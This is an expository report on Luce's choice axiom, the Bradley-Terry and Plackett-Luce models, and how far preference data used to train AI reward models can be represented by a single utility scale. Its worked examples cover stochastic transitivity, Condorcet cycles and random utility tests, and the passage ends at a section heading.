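# Luce's choice axiom as a test of whether AI preference rankings come from a single utility scale

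## Preference data, reward models and the meanings of "independence of irrelevant alternatives"

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom in 1959. It requires that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If people choose tea over coffee three times out of four, the odds are three to one, and they must stay three to one when juice is added to the menu. When the axiom holds, one positive number per option is enough to determine every choice probability. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses of the pairwise version, including chess ratings, wine tasting and journal citations.

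Much of the training of AI chatbots now depends on the same condition. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a model that gives each answer a single number, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. These numbers can reproduce the judgements only if the judgements behave roughly as Luce described.

### How developers collect preference labels

A preference label records a judgement about responses to a prompt, the text that a user sends to a language model. The judgement may come from a paid annotator, an ordinary user or another language model.

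In the most common format for preference data, a judge sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairs are popular because they are simple and fit naturally into statistical models of choice. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and could prefer one, rate them equal or mark them as incomparable. The researchers counted an "equal" rating as half a preference for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the data.

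Interfaces differ in how much they let the judge express. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models that has no midpoint, so the judge has to favour one response. Judges can also pick the best of several options, which is the default for image generators, or rank a whole list from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise verdicts, but they all come from one act of judgement, so they shouldn't be counted as six independent votes. Judges can also score each response separately, for example from one to five or with a thumbs up or down.

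Most of this variety disappears before training starts. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs, reduces each to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, and stores any ratings separately. UltraFeedback, for instance, paired highly rated responses with poorly rated ones. This reduction discards how strongly the judge preferred one response to the other. When the labels began as scores or rankings, it also means assuming that the judge would have made the same choice if shown the two responses side by side.

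### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, the reward r(x, y). It is often a language model with an extra output layer that produces the number. To connect rewards with labels, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

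P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half, a large positive gap into a probability near 1 and a large negative gap into one near 0. Training then adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

L = −average of ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the average runs over all labelled pairs, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives this loss as the common starting point for human and AI preference labels alike. Economists would recognise it as a binary logit, a standard regression for two-way choices.

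Suppose 100 judges compare responses A and B, and 75 choose A. If the model gives both the same reward, it predicts an even split and the average loss is 0.693. If it puts A ahead by 3, it predicts that 95% will choose A, and the loss rises to 0.799 because the model gives the 25 choices of B a very low probability. The loss is lowest, at 0.562, when the predicted share is exactly 75%. Fitting therefore converts the share of judges who chose A into a gap between the two rewards, in this case ln 3, or about 1.10.

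Suppose 90 other judges compare B with a third response, C, and 60 of them choose B. The best-fitting gap between B and C is ln 2, about 0.69. With C at zero, B is at 0.69 and A is at 1.79. The model then predicts that A would beat C by six to one, or 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. This follows from the product rule, which requires odds of three to one and two to one to multiply to six to one. If judges in fact chose A over C only 70% of the time, no three numbers could reproduce all three results.

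Only the differences between rewards are meaningful. Adding 10 to every reward changes neither the predictions nor the loss, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a reward as the probability that an answer is correct. A real reward model also scores far more responses than anyone has compared. Because one network produces all the rewards, training on a label for one pair shifts the predictions for other pairs, including those with responses that no judge has seen.

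The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training of InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others copied. Developers first taught a language model to follow instructions, then trained a reward model on comparisons from about 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the language model against that reward on about 31,000 more prompts. Later recipes have more stages and rely heavily on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics, but they still use preference rewards. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combines preference rewards with checkable tasks. *Open Rubric System* (2026) still describes the single-number reward model as the standard interface for training on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, relies on the same assumption, because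 it fits the same formula to a reward difference implicit in the chatbot's own probabilities.

### Choice sets, odds and log-odds

A choice set is the group of options a judge sees together when making one choice or ranking. An option's choice probability is the rate at which it is chosen from a particular choice set. That rate can describe one judge who answers the same question many times or many judges who each answer once, and the two rates can differ.

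The odds of a over b are the ratio P(a)/P(b), with both probabilities taken from the same choice set. In the example, the odds of A over B are 75 to 25, or 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 1.10 nats. Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and swapping the two options flips the sign. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward gap.

Under Luce's condition, the odds of choosing a over b stay the same when the choice set changes, so the natural measure of a violation is the log-odds shift, the change in ln[P(a)/P(b)] from one choice set to another. Suppose C is added to A and B, and the judges now split 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The odds of A over B have fallen from 3 to about 1.67, a shift of −0.59 nats. With the rewards fitted above, the shares would have been 67, 22 and 11 per cent, leaving the odds at 3.

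AI systems can also be the choosers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) concerns a commercial service that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Customers who compare these probabilities across calls assume that an option's probability does not depend on the rest of the list.

### How the axiom reached AI training

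The pairwise formula is older than the axiom. Ernst Zermelo worked it out in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Luce supplied a reason for it. His book *Individual Choice Behavior* treats a choice as a process in two stages, in which the chooser first narrows the full set T to a smaller set S and then picks from S. The axiom requires the two stages to multiply:

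P(a from T) = P(the choice from T falls in S) × P(a from S).

With the fitted rewards, the probability of choosing A or B from all three responses is 8/9, and the probability of then choosing A over B is 3/4. The product is 2/3, the same 67% as before. Hamilton and colleagues recount that Luce thought this match plausible for simple decisions but expected complex ones to depend on how the chooser groups the options while deciding.

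If every option has some chance of winning, the axiom holds exactly when each option can be given a strength v such that its probability of being chosen is its strength divided by the total strength of the choice set. For example, if responses A, B and C have strengths 6, 2 and 1, A is chosen from the three with probability 6/9, or 2/3. Utility is the logarithm of strength, u = ln v, and corresponds to the reward in a reward model. For two options, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which some writers call the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

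For ranked lists, the rule becomes the Plackett-Luce model, in which the judge chooses the best option, then the best of the rest, and each option keeps the same strength throughout. If A, B and C have strengths 6, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 6/9 × 2/3, or 44%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls Luce's axiom the defining property of the Plackett-Luce model.

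The 2017 experiments with clips applied the idea to AI training. Their report describes its method of fitting rewards as a Bradley-Terry model and as a special case of a choice rule due to Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. The researchers also assumed that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however large the difference in quality, which departs slightly from the axiom. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) states that if annotators follow Luce's rule, the best-fitting reward recovers the logarithm of their underlying preference distribution, up to a constant. Whether they do follow it is, in that paper's words, "essentially an empirical question".

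The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena uses the same formula. Visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, and each model gets one Bradley-Terry score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that because voters see only two answers at a time, all data of this kind can be used to test the product rule, but not whether a third answer on the screen would change the odds between the other two.

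### Three conditions with one name

Luce's axiom is often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but so are two other conditions. Evidence about one of the three can settle little about the other two.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's, on choice probabilities | The other options in the choice set | The odds of a over b | Judges favour A over B by 3 to 1, and still do after C joins |
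| On deterministic choice | Rejected options drop out | The option chosen | Someone who takes A from A, B and C also takes A from A and B |
| Arrow's, on rules that combine rankings | How people rank other options | The group's order of a and b | If voters change only where they place B, the group's order of A and C stays put |

Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, trace the deterministic condition to John Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining. The condition restricts which option wins, but not how often it wins. The judges who moved from 75–25 to a split of 50, 30 and 20 kept A as their favourite throughout, so their top choice satisfies the deterministic condition even though their odds violate Luce's axiom. A panel that satisfies Luce's axiom cannot violate the deterministic condition in its top choice, because fixed strengths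 also fix the favourite. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove that a chooser satisfies Luce's axiom exactly when the set of options with any chance of winning obeys a version of the deterministic condition and the odds among those options stay consistent from one choice set to the next.

Kenneth Arrow's condition, from the theory of voting, keeps the options fixed and varies the voters' opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains it with two sets of three ballots. The voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB in the first set, and BAC, CAB and BCA in the second. Every voter has moved B but kept A and C in the same order, so the condition requires the collective ranking of A and C to be the same both times.

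Those ballots also show how Arrow's condition differs from Luce's axiom. Splitting each ballot into its three pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives three equal rewards for the first set, but puts C about 0.47 above A for the second. The fitting procedure therefore violates Arrow's condition, while the fitted rewards satisfy Luce's axiom exactly, as any list of one number per option does. This matters in practice when judges disagree, because fitting one reward to all their labels combines their rankings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to a hidden social welfare function, the economists' term for a rule that combines individual rankings.

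Prominent scholars have contributed to the confusion over what "independence of irrelevant alternatives" means. Arrow motivated his condition with an example in which a candidate dies after the votes are in. An option disappears but nobody's opinion changes, and scholars still argue over whether he mistook his own condition for another. In 1977, Luce called his axiom a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle, although the economist Paramesh Ray had put Luce's condition "in a different category altogether" in 1973. To keep the conditions distinct, this report uses "Luce's axiom" from here on to mean only the condition on odds.

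A reward model assigns one number to every response whatever the preference labels look like, so a fitted scale is no evidence that the labels came from one. Do the labels behave as if each response had a single utility, unaffected by the responses beside it? If they did, would the judges all have to rank the responses in the same order, or could judges who rank them quite differently together produce the same scale?

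## Why Luce's axiom holds exactly when one scale fits

Luce's axiom holds exactly when a single list of strengths reproduces all the choice probabilities. The proof is short and also gives a way to calculate the strengths.

### The axiom and its proof

Write P(a | S) for the probability of choosing option a from choice set S, and assume for now that every option has some chance in every set that contains it. Luce's axiom is the condition that

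P(a | S) / P(b | S) = P(a | T) / P(b | T)

for any two options a and b and any two choice sets S and T that contain both.

To build a scale from this condition, let T be the full set of options and use each option's choice probability there as its strength, v(a) = P(a | T). Now take any smaller set S and any option a in it. By the axiom, every option b in S satisfies

P(b | S) / P(a | S) = v(b) / v(a).

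Add up both sides over all the options b in S, including a itself. The probabilities P(b | S) sum to 1, so the left side becomes 1 / P(a | S). The right side becomes the total strength of S divided by v(a). Turning both sides upside down gives

P(a | S) = v(a) / (sum of v(b) over all b in S).

Conversely, if this formula holds, P(a | S) and P(b | S) have the same denominator, so their ratio is v(a)/v(b) whatever else S contains.

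Luce's two-stage rule from the previous section also follows. The sum of v over S is the probability that a choice from T falls in S, so the formula becomes P(a | S) = P(a | T) / P(S | T). Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that the two-stage rule and the constant-odds rule are equivalent.

Suppose judges who see three new responses together choose A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Under Luce's axiom, the responses' strengths are in the ratio 6:3:1, and these strengths determine how often the same judges choose each response in any pair.

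| Choice set | A | B | C | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 30% | 10% | A:B = 2, B:C = 3, A:C = 6 |
| A, B | 66.7% | 33.3% | – | A:B = 2 |
| B, C | – | 75% | 25% | B:C = 3 |
| A, C | 85.7% | – | 14.3% | A:C = 6 |

Without the axiom, these four choice sets could produce five independent probabilities, two from the set of three and one from each pair. The scale has only two free numbers, because multiplying all three strengths by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The axiom therefore places three restrictions on the data. With ten options, there are 1,013 choice sets and 4,097 free probabilities, and a scale has to reproduce them all with nine free numbers.

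### When judges see only some of the choice sets

The proof starts from choices among the full set of options, which a dataset of pairwise choices doesn't contain. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) shows what to check instead.

Their condition uses loops. A loop starts at any option, moves at each step to another option that appeared with the current one in some choice set, and eventually returns to the start. The odds for each step come from the choice set in which its two options appeared together. A scale fits the data exactly when the odds around every loop multiply to 1. The product rule covers the loops made of three pairs.

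Suppose some judges see A, B and C together, and other judges compare each of the three with a fourth response, D. No two of these choice sets share two options, so we can't directly compare the odds between any pair across sets. But if A beats B by two to one in the set of three, and B beats D by three to one, a single scale requires A to beat D by six to one. If A did better than B against D but worse than B in the set of three, no scale could fit.

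### What the numbers on the scale mean

The choices determine the strengths only up to a common positive factor. If two lists v and v′ both reproduce the data, then v(a)/v(b) and v′(a)/v′(b) both equal the observed odds, so v′(a)/v(a) is the same for every option. For example, strengths of 6, 3 and 1 give the same choice probabilities as strengths of 60, 30 and 10.

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so utilities, like rewards, are fixed only up to an added constant. The utilities in the example are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Fang and colleagues give two common ways to set the constant, which are to make the utilities sum to zero or to make one option's utility zero.

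Only differences in utility are meaningful. The gap between B and C, at 1.10, is wider than the gap between A and B, at 0.69. But we can't say that A has 1.6 times the utility of B, because adding 10 to both would cut that ratio to 1.06.

Even differences in utility are meaningful only between options that comparisons connect. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that if the options fall into groups with no chain of shared choice sets between them, each group has its own free constant. Judges of reward model data normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the labels leave a separate constant free for every prompt. If a reward model gives 4 to a poem and 2 to a piece of code written for a different prompt, the gap comes from how the network generalises, and the labels provide no evidence that judges would prefer the poem.

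### Noise that produces Luce's formula

There is another way to arrive at the same formula, which starts from a story about what happens inside the chooser. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option makes a momentary impression on a person, who picks the option with the strongest one. The impression is a fixed utility plus random noise:

U(a) = u(a) + ε(a).

This is an early random utility model. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, the bell curve. Luce's formula results if each option's noise is instead drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail on the high side. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley.

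The derivation is easiest with alarm clocks. A Gumbel draw is minus the logarithm of a random waiting time Y that has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Since u(a) = ln v(a), the noisy utility is

U(a) = ln v(a) − ln Y(a) = −ln[Y(a)/v(a)].

The option with the highest noisy utility is therefore the one with the shortest time Y(a)/v(a). Picture one clock per option, each ringing at random at a rate equal to the option's strength. In the example, A's clock rings six times an hour on average, B's three times and C's once. The probability that a's clock rings before all the others is

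∫₀^∞ v(a)e^(−v(a)t) × [product of e^(−v(b)t) over the other options b] dt = v(a) / (sum of all the strengths).

The first factor is the chance that a's clock rings at time t, and the bracket is the chance that no other clock has rung yet. Adding a clock makes the first ring come earlier, but if that ring comes from A or B, it is still twice as likely to come from A.

The noise can also come from differences in taste between people. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that recommends recipes. Each recipe has a base appeal, and each person adds a personal taste for it. If those tastes are independent Gumbel draws, the population's choices follow Luce's formula even though nobody makes a mistake.

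### Is Gumbel noise the only kind that works?

For choices between two options, more than one noise distribution works. The noise affects these choices only through the difference between the two noise terms, so any distribution gives the Bradley-Terry model if that difference follows the model's logistic curve σ. Hamilton and colleagues collect several such ways to derive the model. Yellott cites another suitable distribution, but says its formula fills at least a page and nobody would be tempted to build a theory on it.

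Sets of three restrict the noise much more than pairs do. Yellott considered models that add independent noise from the same distribution to each option's utility. He proved that such a model matches Luce's axiom for pairs and triples, whatever the utilities, only if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which can have any average and spread.

A calculation with the strengths 6, 3 and 1 shows that choices among three options can distinguish noise distributions that pairwise choices cannot. Flipping the Gumbel distribution from left to right, so that the long tail is on the low side, doesn't change the distribution of the difference between two draws. Every pairwise rate therefore stays the same, but the choice rates from the full set change. The last row of the table uses normal noise, with utilities set to match the first two pairwise rates.

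| Noise | A over B | B over C | A over C | A, B and C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 66.7% | 75.0% | 85.7% | 60.0%, 30.0%, 10.0% |
| Flipped Gumbel | 66.7% | 75.0% | 85.7% | 63.5%, 30.6%, 6.0% |
| Normal | 66.7% | 75.0% | 86.5% | 62.1%, 30.4%, 7.5% |

The top two rows have identical pairwise probabilities, so no number of pairwise votes could distinguish them, and the normal row's pairwise probabilities differ from theirs by less than one percentage point. But when all three options are offered, C's share ranges from 6% to 10% across the rows.

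The flipped distribution also explains a result that surprised Luce in 1959. Suppose people sometimes pick the best option and sometimes the worst, using the same noisy impressions for both. Picking the lowest impression is the same as flipping the noise and picking the highest. Because the Gumbel curve is lopsided, the two kinds of choice can't both satisfy the axiom unless people choose every option equally often.

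Yellott also offered a reason to expect Gumbel noise. If someone chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then chooses one drink from a table with ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should be the same both times. Within the same family of models, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of servings. The best of ten Gumbel draws is another Gumbel draw shifted up by ln 10, so each drink gains the same amount. If the noise had an upper limit, the person would almost always take the drink with the highest utility once there were enough servings.

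### Three assumptions in one axiom

In terms of utilities and noise, Luce's axiom combines three assumptions:

- **Utilities do not depend on the choice set.** A judge might find a 200-word answer concise beside a 600-word one and wordy beside a 50-word one. Adding an answer would then change the utilities themselves.
- **The noise is independent across options.** This fails if whatever raises one option on a given occasion, or for a given person, tends to raise a similar option too.
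- **The noise has the logistic form.** Every option gets Gumbel noise with the same spread, so the difference between any two noise terms follows the logistic curve.

A failure of any of them can shift the log-odds. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the noise is not independent. Three messages are guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of the people like dogs and half like cats, so with only "dog" and "cat" on offer, each gets 50 per cent. When "feline" is added, the cat lovers divide evenly between two words for the same animal, and the shares become 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The odds of "dog" over "cat" have doubled, a shift of 0.69 nats, although nobody's preferences have changed.

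In the table's normal row, the noise is independent and every utility stays fixed, but the odds of B over C still rise from 3 to about 4.1 when A joins, a shift of 0.30 nats. These judges have one utility per response, which Thurstone's formula would recover but Luce's can't. So a violation of the axiom rules out a single scale of Luce's kind, but it doesn't prove that judges valued a response differently because of the other options. The kind of option added can help identify the cause, because shared noise shows up mainly when the new option resembles one already there, whereas noise with a different distribution from the one Luce's formula assumes can shift the odds even when the new option resembles nothing else in the set.

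Satisfying the axiom doesn't establish all three assumptions either. Suppose a judge in a generous mood thinks better of every response by the same amount. The noise terms are then correlated, but the shared part cancels when the judge compares responses, so the choices still satisfy the axiom. Yellott concluded that choices alone can't determine the noise distribution if the noise may be correlated.

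### Zero probabilities and deterministic choices

The proof assumed that every option has some chance of being chosen. Positive strengths can make a probability tiny but never zero, and real data often contain options that nobody chose. Some of these zeros are accidents of sampling. If A beats B by nine to one and B beats C by nine to one, Luce's axiom implies that A beats C by 81 to one. In fifty comparisons of A and C, C would then get no votes about 54% of the time. Horan points out in *Extended Luce Rules* that Luce mentioned small samples as a possible source of zeros.

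Luce's 1959 axiom had a second clause for options that truly have no chance. If an option never wins against some other member of the choice set, removing it must leave the probabilities of the rest unchanged. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead keep only the two-stage rule and allow probabilities of zero in it. By their theorem from the previous section, the options then fall into tiers, and Luce's formula gives the choice probabilities within the highest tier available.

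The two treatments allow different data. Horan shows that Luce's version allows A to beat C every time even when A against B and B against C are both uncertain. Tiers rule this out. Two options that each sometimes beat the other must share a tier, so A, B and C would all be in the same tier, and C would sometimes beat A.

Language models can produce the extreme case, in which every choice is certain. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. A judge that answers with a single letter divides its log-odds between the letters by the temperature before sampling. Suppose it chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at 0.1 the judge picks A 99.9% of the time. The axiom holds at each temperature, but halving the temperature doubles every utility difference, so utilities measured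 at different temperatures are not in the same units.

At temperature zero, the judge always picks A. B and C both have probability zero in the full set, so the odds between them are 0/0, and we can't use the proof to assign them positive strengths. Asking about B and C alone would show that B wins, but not by how much. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 predict the same answers as strengths of 600, 2 and 1.

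At temperature zero, a researcher can test only the ordering, by checking whether A still wins after C drops out and whether the pairwise winners form a cycle. A judge can pass both checks and still violate Luce's axiom at other temperatures. For example, the previous section described judges whose odds shifted by 0.59 nats when C joined. A model with their probabilities would answer A with or without C at temperature zero, so the researcher would not see the shift. To detect it, the researcher needs either repeated answers at a higher temperature or the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

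## What passing or failing the axiom says about a shared ordering

Luce's axiom can hold perfectly among judges who share no ranking and fail among judges who all follow the same one. It restricts only choice probabilities, and very different groups of judges can produce the same probabilities.

### Judges who disagree can pass

Three responses, a, b and c, can be ranked in six ways. Suppose there are 600 judges, 100 of them hold each ranking, and every judge always picks the available response they rank highest. The judges then split evenly over every pair, and when all three responses are available, each gets 200 votes. The odds between any two responses are one to one in every choice set, so the axiom holds exactly, with equal strengths for all three responses, even though only a sixth of the judges hold any one ranking.

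The axiom can also hold when the strengths differ. The judges in the previous section, whose choices gave A, B and C strengths in the ratio 6:3:1, could all have fixed rankings, in these proportions:

| Ranking | ABC | BAC | ACB | CAB | BCA | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of judges | 45.0% | 25.7% | 15.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

These are the Plackett-Luce probabilities for those strengths, and they reproduce the choice rates in every pair and in the full set. The scale ranks A first, B second and C third, but 55% of the judges rank them in a different order. The strengths also don't describe any individual judge, since each judge would make the same choice every time.

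### Judges who share a scale can fail

As the previous section showed, normal noise can shift the odds between two responses when a third is added. It also breaks the product rule when judges see only pairs. For example, all judges could share the same utilities, 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, with normal noise added to each. If the difference between two noise terms has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that a beats b is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of 1, which is 0.841. The probability that b beats c is the same, and the probability that a beats c is the area to the left of 2, or 0.977.

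If the odds are 5.3 for a over b and 5.3 for b over c, the product rule predicts odds of 28 for a over c. The actual odds are 43, which is 0.42 nats higher in log-odds. The axiom fails even though these judges share both a scale and an ordering.

A failure of this kind causes little error. If the judges compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts rates of 84.9%, 84.9% and 96.9%, all within one percentage point of the true rates, and it ranks the responses correctly. Hamilton and colleagues note that the logistic and normal versions usually give very similar fits in practice.

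### Consistent judges whose majority goes in a circle

Suppose instead that the judges form three equal groups, which rank the responses abc, bca and cab. Two-thirds of all judges prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who analysed it in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's writings on church elections in the thirteenth century.

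The odds around the cycle multiply to 8, but the product rule requires 1. Every judge is consistent, and the cycle appears only in their pooled answers. A fitted Bradley-Terry model gives every option the same reward, as with the same three rankings in the example of Arrow's condition, so the rewards show neither the cycle nor the groups.

One person can produce the same pattern. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two places to meet. In 20 out of 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. The student starts to doubt her rationality, but she explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, which is beside the alumni centre on Mondays,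 beside the library on Wednesdays and across the street from the coffee shop on Fridays. Her ordering is consistent on any given day but changes with the day.

### What pairwise choices can rule out

A failure of the product rule has many possible explanations, so researchers also test weaker conditions. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines three grades of stochastic transitivity. Suppose a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time.

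- **Strong:** a beats c at least as often as the larger of those two rates.
- **Moderate:** a beats c at least as often as the smaller of them.
- **Weak:** a beats c at least half the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two fixed utilities and rises with that difference, whatever the exact shape of the noise. If a ranks above b and b above c, the difference between a and c is the sum of the other two differences, so it is at least as large as either. A violation therefore rules out the Bradley-Terry model, Thurstone's model with equal normal noise, and every other single scale with independent noise from one distribution. It doesn't rule out a shared ordering, because judges who agree on the order might still make unusually many mistakes when they compare a with c.

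A violation of weak stochastic transitivity rules out more than a violation of Luce's axiom alone. If all judges shared an ordering and erred less than half the time on every pair, the majority would always choose the response that ranked higher in that ordering, so majority choices could not form a cycle. A cycle could still come from a mixture of orderings, as the adviser's choices illustrate.

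To test whether some mixture of orderings could explain the choices, researchers use the triangle inequality. Write p(ab) for the probability that a beats b. Every mixture of orderings satisfies

p(ab) + p(bc) + p(ca) ≤ 2.

Any single ordering can agree with at most two of the statements "a is above b", "b is above c" and "c is above a", so it contributes at most 2 to the sum. An average of such contributions therefore cannot exceed 2.

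The adviser's rates add up to exactly 2, the most that a mixture of orderings allows. If each of the three rates in the cycle were 0.8, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture could produce them. The preferences behind the answers would have to form a cycle at least 40% of the time.

Regenwetter and his co-authors contrast the adviser with a colleague who chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices form a perfect order, but he can't be choosing the nearer place each time. Whenever the coffee shop is nearer than the alumni centre, either the library must be nearer than the alumni centre or the coffee shop must be nearer than the library. Each of those happens at most 10% of the time, so if he always chose the nearer place, he would choose the coffee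 shop over the alumni centre at most 20% of the time. He does so 30% of the time.

The table shows which of the conditions each of these cases meets. It also includes a population in which 60% of judges rank the responses abc, 20% bca and 20% cab.

| Judges | a over b | b over c | a over c | Product rule | Strong | Weak | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rankings, equally common | 50% | 50% | 50% | Holds | Holds | Holds | 1.50 |
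| One scale with normal noise | 84.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | Fails | Holds | Holds | 1.71 |
| Rankings abc, bca, cab at 60%, 20%, 20% | 80% | 80% | 60% | Fails | Fails | Holds | 2.00 |
| Rankings abc, bca, cab, equally common | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | Fails | Fails | Fails | 2.00 |
| The adviser's colleague | 90% | 90% | 70% | Fails | Fails | Holds | 2.10 |
| Cycle with rates of 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 20% | Fails | Fails | Fails | 2.40 |

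The colleague passes weak stochastic transitivity but fails the triangle inequality, and the adviser does the opposite, so neither condition implies the other. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper, reports that three-quarters of all possible combinations of three pairwise rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and two-thirds satisfy the triangle inequality. With five options, only about 5% of combinations satisfy all the triangle inequalities, so passing is a more demanding test than with three.

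For up to five options, the triangle inequalities are also sufficient, so if a set of pairwise rates satisfies them, some mixture of orderings reproduces those rates. Larger sets require further inequalities, and the full list has 910 for six options and 87,472 for seven.

One weakness of the triangle test is that it assumes mistakes are equally likely on every pair or come from noise in the utilities. A man whose ordering never changed, but who answered the three comparisons wrongly 10%, 10% and 30% of the time, would match the colleague's rates exactly and so break the inequality.

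The other weakness is that random answers pass easily, since three rates of 0.5 add up to only 1.5. A judge model with cyclic rates of 0.8 has odds of four to one on each pair. Doubling its temperature halves the log-odds, which reduces the odds to two to one and the rates to two-thirds. The judge then passes the triangle test, although its preferences are no more coherent. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) found in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that language models passed more often at higher temperatures, and they thought this was the likely reason. Raising the temperature cannot fix a failure of weak stochastic transitivity, because it does not change which option is more likely to win.

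### What an added option can rule out

Pairwise choices can fail to reveal large disagreements among judges. Suppose half of the judges rank the responses abc and the other half rank them cba. Every pair splits evenly, just as it does when all six rankings are equally common, so the product rule holds. But when the judges choose among all three responses, a and c each get half of the votes and b gets none, which violates Luce's axiom.

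A mixture of orderings must still satisfy regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises another option's share. This is because anyone with a fixed ranking who picks b from a, b and c would also pick b from a and b alone. A violation of regularity therefore rules out every mixture of orderings and, more generally, every random utility model. It implies that the added option changed how some judges compared the others.

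In an earlier section's example, adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" lowered the share of "cat" and left that of "dog" unchanged, so regularity held. But in the first section's example, adding C to A and B raised B's share from 25 to 30 per cent. This violates regularity, so no mixture of fixed rankings can explain it. People sometimes violate regularity in experiments too, as a later section describes.

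With three options, regularity is all that a random utility model requires. Larger sets need the conditions that Henry Block and Jacob Marschak published in 1960. These conditions use differences between choice rates to work out how many judges hold certain rankings. The simplest case is

P(a from a, b) − P(a from a, b, c) = share of judges who rank c, a, b.

The formula gives the share of judges who choose a over b but switch to c when c is added. If all six rankings are equally common, it gives 1/2 − 1/3, or one-sixth, as it should. If the judges are split evenly between abc and cba, it gives 1/2 − 1/2, or zero.

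With a fourth option, d, the share of judges who rank both c and d above a, and a above b, is

P(a from a, b) − P(a from a, b, c) − P(a from a, b, d) + P(a from a, b, c, d).

Suppose a wins 50% of the votes against b, 30% when either c or d is added, and 5% when both are. These figures satisfy regularity, because a's share never rises when an option is added. But the formula gives −5%, and a share of judges can't be negative. Adding c alone takes 20% of the judges away from a, and so does adding d alone. Adding both can therefore take away at most 40%, but a has lost 45%.

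The general rule starts with an option's choice probability in one set, subtracts its probabilities in all sets made by adding one more option, adds those in all sets made by adding two, and so on. The result must never be negative. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that a random utility model, which is a mixture of orderings, can reproduce the choice probabilities from every possible choice set if and only if they satisfy all of these Block-Marschak inequalities. With four or more options, the mixture may not be unique, because two mixtures that have no ranking in common can produce the same probabilities.

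### Two meanings of "random utility model"

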